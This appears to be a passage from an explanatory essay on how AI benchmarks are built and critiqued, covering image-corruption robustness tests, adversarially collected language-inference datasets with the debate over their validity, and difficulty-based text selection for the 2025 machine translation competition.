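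The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the clearest outliers on ImageNetV2 had all been trained on far more data than standard ImageNet contains. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5 points. But more data did not always improve effective robustness, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images as EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent scored −0.2. Even the largest gains were small compared with the drop in accuracy, and Taori and colleagues concluded that handling natural shifts would probably require new algorithmic ideas.

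This is strong evidence about the methods and models of 2020, but weaker evidence about synthetic tests in general, because the result depends on which natural shifts one takes as the target.

### Counterexamples: paintings and blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that training on artificially altered images does not help with natural shifts. They built ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced this to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%. Pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the error on renditions only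 to 62.8%.

The second counterexample bears more directly on ImageNet-C. Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared results on these with results on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs. Every method that helped on simulated blur also helped on real blur. With DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNet-50's error fell from 65% to 45% on the simulated blurs and from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real ones, about a third as much.

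"The Many Faces of Robustness" also reports natural shifts on which these methods did little. One dataset contained Google Street View images of shopfronts, with training images from North America. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on new shopfronts from the same region and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On a clothing dataset that varied garment size, viewpoint and how much of each garment was hidden, no method helped substantially beyond what its accuracy on the original data explained.

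Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own comparison and confirmed the gain. ResNet-50 trained with both methods had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Models trained on a billion Instagram images did even better on ImageNet-R, but the test may not have been a real distribution shift for them. Basart and colleagues note that renditions are common on Instagram, and Taori and colleagues caution that it is unclear how many the training images include.

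The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to summarise the data. A few counterexamples show that synthetic training sometimes helps with natural shifts, which is consistent with Taori and colleagues' statement that transfer was often slight or absent. Basart and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference: the methods help when a shift changes texture and fine detail, as paintings and blur do, but not when it changes geography or architecture. They conclude that robustness is not a single quantity, so no single test can measure it.

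### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If corruptions differ in what they predict, choosing them more carefully might make a better test. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started from 40 candidate corruptions. For each pair, they trained one network on each corruption and measured how much of the resulting robustness carried over to the other. Two corruptions overlap strongly if training on either one also protects against the other. Grouping the candidates by their pattern of overlaps gave six categories, five of which had a recognisable theme: changes of position and shape, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, and colour.

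They then generated thousands of small benchmarks from these categories and measured how well each predicted the losses of 21 models on five natural test sets. With six corruptions per benchmark, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. Uneven benchmarks, with many corruptions from one category and few from another, did worse than balanced ones of the same size. The best design, with three corruptions from each category, had an average correlation of 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

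This improvement is modest and did not hold for ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785. These figures are not comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues correlated plain drops in accuracy without subtracting what standard accuracy predicts. Their result is still useful for benchmark design. Adding a fourth kind of noise to a benchmark that already has three gives it little new coverage and favours models that handle noise well.

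### Practical datasets and changed rankings

All of these test sets use ImageNet's classes, so they cannot be used to measure whether progress on ImageNet carries over to other tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six existing datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras or classifying satellite images. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. On some tasks, altering the training images helped even where a newer architecture did not.

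Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different in most other ways, and retrained the main architectures of the ImageNet years on it. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each one improved on earlier ones by a similar amount on both datasets.

These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the pictures and classes but kept the scale and general form of the task. The practical datasets Fang and colleagues used are much smaller and more specialised, so a design that learns well from a million varied pictures may have little advantage on them. Accuracy carries over less well than the ranking of models, as the drops on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet had already suggested. A team choosing a model for satellite images in 2023 would have learned something from ImageNet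 rankings, but would have been wise to test several candidates on its own pictures.

### When the training data contains the corruptions: LAION-C

ImageNet-C tested how models handle unfamiliar damage only when they were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many later models were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, where blur and compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that for these models ImageNet-C no longer measures what it was built to measure. A high score may mean that a model handles unfamiliar damage well, or only that its training data included many blurry pictures. This resembles contamination, except that the training data contains the type of damage and not the test images.

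The paper that introduced LAION-C, a newer test, offers three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images. First, a search of LAION, a public collection of web images used for training, easily found pictures resembling each group of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, recent models scored so high on ImageNet-C that little separated them. Third, the paper reports a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, based on features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

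LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. "Mosaic" rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a photograph similar in colour to the part it replaces. "Stickers" pastes patches of other images over the picture, and "Geometric Shapes" covers it with overlapping stars, circles and squares. "Glitched" shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces the colours, "Vertical Lines" redraws it as bent vertical strokes, and "Luminance Checkerboard" lightens and darkens alternate squares. Each distortion has five levels of difficulty, and Li and colleagues tuned the hardest until either people or a typical 2020s vision model could only guess. To make the test practical for human volunteers, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair.

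A distortion could make a test hard simply by destroying the information in the picture, so Li and colleagues checked how much remained. They fine-tuned a large model pretrained on LAION, using other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
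| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Enough of each distorted picture in LAION-C evidently survives for a model to recognise most objects. But training on these distortions can add more than 40 points to a model's score on some of them, so the test could easily lose its purpose. Li and colleagues ask that nobody train on LAION-C except for analysis.

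One study compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who made 11,400 judgements in a darkened laboratory. The best models matched the best people on the Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines distortions, although people did better than every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model was far ahead of the best person. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people in each condition somewhat favours the models, but that is unlikely to explain the large gaps. The models also made different mistakes from people, so their success does not mean that they see pictures the way people do.

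LAION-C separates models better than older tests do. Among nine models pretrained on LAION data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests of this kind. Part of this spread is by design, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that gave models trouble and then set their strength. These choices also make the low scores weak evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, since a familiar distortion can be hard if it is strong enough. The distance measure is better evidence on that point.

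LAION-C covers less of what models meet in real photographs. Cameras rarely produce a mosaic of other photographs, for example, and Li and colleagues accept that the distortions have to be highly artificial. They treat the test as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in use. That assumption needs its own test, because ImageNet-C predicted natural shifts unevenly. One way to test it is to check whether models that rank high on LAION-C also have high effective robustness on new photographs.

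### Corruptions for a particular use: DeepBench

Another response to the limits of ImageNet-C is to choose corruptions that suit a specific application. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepBench for this purpose. A user describes where the images come from and how they may vary. A language model, GPT-4o by default, then picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list, and the program applies them to the user's images. For example, it adds clouds to satellite images and rain to images taken from a car.

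The program can score a model without knowing the correct answers. It records the model's answer for the undamaged image and counts how often that answer changes when the image is damaged. In the experiments, models that changed their answers more often were also less accurate on damaged images, usually with a correlation close to −1. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is scored as perfectly robust.

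Koddenbrock and colleagues tried DeepBench on six uses, including driving, factory inspection and food photography. The models they tested match images to written labels, so they can classify pictures without training on the task. The best model depended on the use. Of seven versions of one model, CLIP, a small one called ViT-B/32 had the lowest corruption error on driving scenes but the second highest on food. It did well on driving because it was more accurate to begin with, scoring 82% on undamaged images against 69% for the reference version. By the relative measure, which subtracts the errors on undamaged images, it was the least robust of the seven on driving. It might still suit someone who mainly wants correct answers, but it is a riskier choice if conditions will be much worse than those tested.

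DeepBench relies on GPT-4o to judge which corruptions are relevant to each use, which takes little effort but makes the benchmark only as sound as those judgements. Koddenbrock and colleagues ran each request ten times, found the choices stable, and checked them against short lists of corruptions that were obviously suitable or unsuitable for each use. GPT-4o never chose rain for medical scans, for instance. These checks catch absurd choices, but they don't show that the chosen corruptions resemble the faults of real equipment in kind, strength or frequency. The tasks were also simpler than the names of the uses suggest. In the medical task, models identified the type of scan, such as a knee X-ray or a mammogram, and in the factory task they named the object without looking for defects. A hospital or a factory would need to know how well a model finds disease or defects in images from its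 own machines.

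## Language understanding: questions collected because a model got them wrong

Language research has many counterparts to ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that one network had misclassified. Some researchers have gone further and paid people to write new questions until a model fails. Researchers disagree about whether these questions can serve as a benchmark.

Much of the dispute concerns natural language inference, a task meant to test whether a system can identify what follows from a text. The system reads a short passage (the context) and a sentence (the hypothesis), then decides whether the context makes the hypothesis definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). If the context reports that gunmen killed a newspaper editor, "the editor is dead" is an entailment, "the editor died of old age" is a contradiction, and "the editor had two children"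 is neutral.

By 2019, the best models scored above 90% on SNLI and MNLI, two large collections of such pairs. They did so partly because the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits that gave away many answers. For example, a contradiction may contain "not" more often than an entailment does. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a model on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 71% of SNLI correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

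### Writing against a live model

For the Adversarial NLI benchmark, Nie and colleagues had writers compete with a model in three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A writer gets a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model predicts the label, and the writer sees how probable it rates each option. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
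3. If the model is wrong, the writer notes why it may have failed.
4. Two other people check the label, with a third to break ties. The researchers discard the example if the writer and the checkers still disagree.
5. The test set takes only checked examples that fooled the model. The training set also takes examples that the model got right. The researchers then train a stronger model on the enlarged data and start the next round.

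In round 1, writers tried to fool BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, each trained from a different random starting point. The program picked a copy at random each turn so that writers could not just exploit the quirks of one. Contexts came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and round 3 added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to articles.

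Fooling the model became harder after round 1. Valid errors made up 18.3% of the examples in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3 (6.9% for round 3's Wikipedia passages alone). The mean time per valid error rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2, then fell to 284 in round 3.

The scores at release, in per cent, were:

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
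|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| BERT | All, including Adversarial NLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet | All, including Adversarial NLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa | All, including Adversarial NLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |

Models that scored very high on SNLI did no better than guessing on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI until they had trained on adversarial examples, and not much better afterwards. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that even the largest language models it tested did not exceed 70% on Adversarial NLI, though they scored substantially higher on other inference benchmarks. That result is two years old and may not hold for the models of late 2026. Researchers still use single rounds of the test. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and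 Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses round 2, and *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3.

Some of the remaining errors on inference tests may not be errors. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) quotes a finding by Madaan and colleagues that most of the "incorrect" predictions concern questions on which people may also disagree.

### AFLite: removing what a simple classifier can guess

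A cheaper method starts from questions that already exist and deletes the easy ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

1. Train a strong model, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the data (a tenth, for SNLI), and set that part aside.
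2. Run the model on every remaining item and record its features, the list of numbers it computes just before giving an answer.
3. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the features of one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat with many random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
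5. Delete the k items with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a threshold τ. Go back to step 3 with the items that are left, and stop when fewer than k items qualify or the set reaches its minimum size.

Suppose the classifiers predict one item's label 50 times and are right 47 times. The item's predictability is 0.94, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for deletion. The idea is that an item simple classifiers get right this often probably contains a giveaway like the "not" above. AFLite's main attraction is that it needs no list of known giveaways.

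On SNLI, the strictest filter cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete items that are easy for good reasons as well as those that contain giveaways.

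RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people before the filtering and 15.2 points below them after it. This reversal is poor evidence about which understands language better, because the filter used RoBERTa's features to decide which items to keep. A filter could equally use human mistakes.

### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the live method into a public web platform. It began with four tasks: inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for setting up new tasks. Kiela and colleagues hoped that a test people kept renewing would not saturate as its predecessors had, such as GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks that saturated in about a year.

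Creating and checking an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues argue that the higher cost could still be good value if the resulting tests stay useful for longer.

### Difficulty and validity

Samuel Bowman of New York University is the best-known critic of these methods. In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he criticizes datasets built entirely from examples on which a specific system fails. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a later test, were also filtered by whether models failed them.

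Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that making a test harder does not make it a better measure of the task. They call a benchmark valid if a clearly higher score on it is strong evidence that a system is better at the task, so a valid test has to cover everything the task requires. A test made of one model's failures leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if other models cannot do it.

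An experiment on question answering measured this loss. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the ordinary way or with a bonus for fooling a model. In matched sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. For "who", the numbers were 220 and 159. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so the writers asked about other things. A new model that was very bad at dates would lose few points on the adversarial set.

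Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial collection can produce unnatural questions, and they suggest several remedies. On the sentiment task, workers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch. Kiela and colleagues also recommend testing models on every past round and on good ordinary test sets, so that scores still reflect skills that question writers have stopped testing. *Dynaboard* (2021) reports that the platform did this for inference by combining SNLI, MNLI and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI in its scoring.

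Adding ordinary questions largely repairs the coverage, but it also means accepting Bowman's premise that adversarial questions don't provide that coverage on their own. Human checking can establish that a label is right, but not that the questions are a fair sample of the task.

Kiela and colleagues think the worst case is more interesting than the average case, because the worst case is what matters when a system does critical work. That is a good reason to look for failures, but a weaker reason to test every model on the same fixed set of questions, since the worst case for RoBERTa may not be the worst case for another system.

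### Zero by design

Bowman's next premise is that the targeted model scores zero on such a test whatever its ability, because the test leaves out every question that model got right. BERT's 0.0% in round 1 is an example. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so they also score low. Bowman calls the result a ranking artefact, a predictable pattern in a benchmark's ranking that does not come from the systems' ability.

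Adversarial NLI shows such a pattern. The RoBERTa models that writers tried to fool in round 2 scored 19.3% on that round's test, while BERT, with much the same training data, scored 32.6%. In round 3, RoBERTa scored 20.4% and BERT 33.4%. Yet RoBERTa did better than BERT on SNLI, MNLI and round 1. With 1,000 and 1,200 test items, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance, though XLNet's 1.8-point lead over RoBERTa on round 2 in the table above could be.

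Bowman and Dahl worry about the incentive created by building a test from questions that a model got wrong. A new model can rank higher by making fewer mistakes than the targeted model, or just by making different ones, since the test leaves out the questions that would reveal them. A developer could even aim for different mistakes by avoiding the targeted model's training data.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Bowman co-wrote and which examined two construction methods, AFLite and live writing. For AFLite, Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model whose features guide the filter, and then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

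The filtered sets were harder, and more so with a stronger adversary. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' rankings changed from one adversary to the next. Filtering with a model's own features usually lowered its rank by several places and never raised it. On two datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though the exact order varied.

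Some of this instability may be noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. Noise wouldn't explain why models consistently fell in the rankings on the sets built from their own errors.

For questions that people write live against a model, Phang and colleagues had only existing datasets to study, and they drew more cautious conclusions. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models trained on ordinary data scored at chance, and a few of the largest did better. RoBERTa, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored well below chance.

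The usual reply is to put several different models in the loop. The copies of RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3 were too alike to test this idea, but the fourth inference round, on Dynabench, used two models with different designs. Phang and colleagues agree that a mixed group of adversaries might reduce the penalty on any one of them. It would not stop AFLite from favouring items whose labels the original annotators disagreed about, which is another fault they found. Kiela and colleagues admit that no group of current models can stand in for future ones. They assume that a varied group of good models comes close enough, which is plausible but unproven.

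### What a low score means

Bowman's last premise is that the absolute score loses its meaning. Any system or person that makes some mistakes, or some debatable judgements, would score zero on some test. Someone who answers 9,800 of 10,000 questions correctly would score 0% on a test made of the other 200. A person who answers only 6,000 correctly would also score 0% on a test made of their own mistakes, even though their accuracy on the full set was 60% rather than 98%.

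Adversarial NLI kept only examples whose labels other people had confirmed, which shows that its questions have answers people can agree on. But discarding the disputed examples also removes many that people would get wrong, so comparing human and model scores on the rest favours people. Bowman adds that a writer who sees the model's answer may unintentionally settle a debatable case against the model.

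Part of Bowman's concern is that readers may take a score near zero as proof that language models hardly work. Bowman thinks researchers who encourage this reading will lose credibility when they warn about systems capable enough to be dangerous.

Measuring how hard a model is to fool is more informative. The valid error rates from the three rounds do this, provided the writers and contexts stay comparable. Bowman accepts adversarial collection for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how hard each was to fool, so that no system is tested on questions chosen to defeat another.

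For fixed benchmarks, Bowman recommends deciding which kinds of language matter, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample, and checking it thoroughly. This method is slow, and it also gets harder as models improve. Bowman and Dahl note that a few thousand hard questions can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes far more. A representative test must eventually either grow very large or become less representative by favouring harder items.

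Both sides agree that adversarial examples are useful for diagnosis. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels the development examples from all three rounds by the kind of reasoning they require. Nie and colleagues had earlier examined 500 examples from each round and found that 38% of those from round 1 involved numbers or quantities, such as working out someone's age from dates. Bowman suggests using findings like these to decide what an ordinary test should cover.

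### Training on adversarial examples

Such examples might still make good training data, even if they make a poor test. In Adversarial NLI, training on them helped, at least on similar examples. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, accuracy on the benchmark's round 1 development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while accuracy on SNLI barely changed.

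Kaushik and colleagues trained three models on questions from each group of writers, then tested them on adversarial sets from earlier work and on 12 other question-answering datasets. Adversarial training usually raised scores on the adversarial sets. One RoBERTa model answered 21.9% of questions written to fool RoBERTa exactly right, compared with 12.8% after ordinary training. Adversarial training usually lowered scores on the 12 other datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after ordinary training, and by more than ten points on six. On a set of biomedical questions, it was exactly right 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled BERT.

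The random assignment makes this strong evidence about a single round of collection. Training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions usually worked better than training only on those that had fooled the model, so selecting for failure seems to have narrowed the data further. Mixing the adversarial questions with the original training data, as Kiela and colleagues had recommended, reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it everywhere.

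More rounds might help, because writers have to find new weaknesses as the model improves. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tried 20 rounds on ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 separate examples that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

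Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, while people scored 93.2%. The adversarial data also helped a newer model that had not been used to collect it, though by a smaller margin. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but by round 20 more ordinary data brought little improvement.

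All of these gains were on the same ten passages. On two outside tests, MNLI and HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they started from. Repeated rounds can produce more varied training data and better results on familiar material without making a model more robust elsewhere.

Filtering gave somewhat better results on outside tests. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a version of SNLI that AFLite had cut to a third of its original size. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on one of the three kinds of trap in HANS and also rose on the other two, but it changed little on several other outside tests. Because HANS is itself a targeted test set, the gains show that filtering can reduce reliance on one known shortcut. Neither study measured a system in everyday use.

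### AdvScore: hard for models, answerable by people

If failure by one model is a bad reason to keep a question, a better one might be that capable people answer it and models in general do not. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn this into a measure called AdvScore. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The chance that someone with skill β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly is

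p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where γ, the question's discrimination, measures how sharply the chance rises with skill. An ambiguous question has a γ near zero, since skill hardly helps with it. The score of a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. δ measures how much the chance of success varies among the most expert people, and it lowers the score of questions that may be badly posed. κ raises the score of questions that separate strong from weak answerers, and equals 1 − exp(−γ) when γ is positive.

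For example, suppose an invented question has θ = 0 and γ = 1, with skilled people at β = 1 and skilled models at β = 0. People have a 73.1% chance of answering correctly and models have a 50% chance, so the difference, μ, is 0.231. With δ = 0.05 and κ = 0.632, the score is 0.231 / 1.05 × 1.632 = 0.36. If the models were the more skilled group, μ and the score would be negative.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. They report 9,347 human responses in their summary but list more in their description of the data. The average scores were 0.31 for AdvQA, 0.13 for TrickMe, −0.07 for FM2 and −0.21 for Bamboogle. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years, while AdvQA's score fell least. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, meaning they had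 become easier for skilled models than for skilled people.

It is believable that the older sets have aged, since their writers targeted models that are now obsolete. AdvQA's lead is less certain because Sung and colleagues built it themselves, used AdvScore to decide which of its writers won prizes, and had only 182 questions left after editing. Trivia experts and ordinary online workers answered AdvQA, but only online workers answered Bamboogle, and a weaker group of people lowers μ just as a stronger group of models does. The comparison also stops at models from 2024. AdvScore removes the dependence on a single targeted model and makes a dataset's decline visible, but a dataset could score highly and still cover only a narrow part of the task.

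## Machine translation: choosing difficult texts, and the mathematics of the choice

Machine translation researchers can pick hard test items without first running the competing systems on them. They did so in 2025 for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a yearly competition on new texts. By 2024 the best systems scored close to the maximum and to human translators, which made them hard to tell apart in the competition.

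### Predicting difficulty from the source text

In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) define a text's difficulty by the quality of its translation. If human raters give a system's translations of two texts 60 and 90 out of 100, the first text was harder for that system to translate into that language. Their language model, Sentinel-src, predicts this score from the source text alone. It was trained on texts from earlier WMT competitions and the scores their translations received.

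Proietti and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test how well several predictors ranked the WMT 2024 texts by difficulty. The correlation is 1 if a predictor's ranking matches the ranking from human scores, and about 0 if its ranking is random.

| Way of predicting difficulty | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |
| Asking GPT-4o, with the target language given | 0.080 |
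| Length of the text | 0.121 |
| Translating with four other systems and scoring the results automatically | 0.177 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 |
| Upper bound for a predictor that gives each text one score for all systems and languages | 0.224 |

A correlation of 0.182 is low. Ignoring ties, it means the program orders about 59% of pairs of texts correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The upper bound is also low, because different texts are hard for different systems. The scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 on the same texts had a correlation of only 0.22, and no system's scores correlated above 0.14 with a human translator's. Still, a weak predictor can be useful when there is plenty of text to choose from, since the 10% of texts it rates hardest should be harder on average than the rest.

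Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how the organisers used a newer version of the program:

1. They collected more text than they needed. For speech, they took excerpts of 30 to 50 seconds from about 2,700 YouTube videos per language and transcribed them automatically.
2. The program scored every paragraph, and the average over a document's paragraphs became the document's score.
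3. They kept the documents with the hardest scores. For speech, this meant discarding 90%.
4. They read what was left and threw out ill-formed or garbled texts, which are hard to translate for uninteresting reasons. Only about a third of the remaining speech excerpts survived this check.

They did this for news, speech and social media posts, but had too little material to do it for stories, school exercises and dialogues. They also made the test harder in other ways, for example by limiting English news to opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style.

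The program gives a text the same score for every system, so it does not single out one competitor, as filtering on that competitor's mistakes would. This avoids the worst of the ranking artefacts seen in language understanding. But the program learned from the scores of past systems, so it may miss texts that are hard only for newer ones.

The 2025 texts were harder than the 2024 texts, but only partly because of how they were selected. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to score translations from both years, and measured difficulty as 100 minus the average quality score.

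| Type of text | Difficulty in 2024 | Difficulty in 2025 | Average words per passage, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 8.3 | 17.3 | 73 and 145 |
| News | 6.4 | 14.3 | 54 and 95 |
| Social media | 10.1 | 11.8 | 16 and 98 |
| Literary (not selected for difficulty) | 8.3 | 9.9 | 38 and 117 |

Speech and news became about twice as difficult. The difficulty of social media posts rose hardly more than that of the literary texts, which the program had not selected. Passages also became longer in all four groups, and longer passages tend to score as more difficult, so the table doesn't show how much of the increase came from selection and how much from length.

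### Sixty systems and human judges

The 2025 competition compared 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers added 24, mostly general-purpose language models. Automatic measures narrowed the field to about 18 systems for each of 16 language pairs, and human annotators then judged those. For most pairs, the annotators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. They saw only the half of the test on which the systems' translations differed most from one another. This second selection makes better use of the annotators' time, but it makes the scores even less representative of typical texts.

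Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Professional human translations were in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. For most passages, at least one system scored 90 or more, so the texts were hard but not impossible.

How well the test separated systems depended heavily on the language pair. From English into Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.6, GPT-4.1 68.0 and the lowest system 10.5. From Czech into Ukrainian, everything the annotators judged scored between 80.1 and 92.9. From English into Ukrainian, the best three systems were statistically tied at 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5. Even with difficult texts, the top systems still scored close together for some language pairs.

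Some low scores had little to do with translation quality. Speech was the hardest type of text, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Annotators compared the translations with the original video, so a faithful translation of a wrong transcript could lose points. In Maasai, a language of Kenya, the best system scored 9.8 and the professional human translation 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that translation into Maasai is largely unusable. But because the human translation scored about as low as the best system and the annotators agreed so little with one another, I suspect that a poor reference translation or unreliable judging partly explains the scores.

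The automatic rankings were misleading at the top. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system based on a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first in them for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it with a reward based on similar automatic measures. Human annotators placed it eighth from English into Japanese and fifth from English into Icelandic, although they also found it the best of the smaller, openly available systems.

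### Six specialised test suites

The organisers also invited other researchers to "help us break LLMs" (large language models) with test suites, each a set of texts that tests for one known type of problem. Six groups took part, all with English source texts.

| Subject | Translation into | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and phrasing, covering 55 linguistic phenomena | Russian | Even the best systems copied English word order and misused verb forms |
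| Gender of a first-person writer | Russian, Serbian | Most systems preferred masculine forms |
| Terms from European Economic Area law | Icelandic | Systems had trouble keeping terms accurate and consistent |
| Sports | Icelandic | Specialised vocabulary remained a considerable difficulty |
| Legal sentences | Hindi | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Llama 4 Maverick did best |
| Reddit posts with misspellings, abbreviations and slang | 12 languages | Systems varied widely in how they handled unusual spelling |

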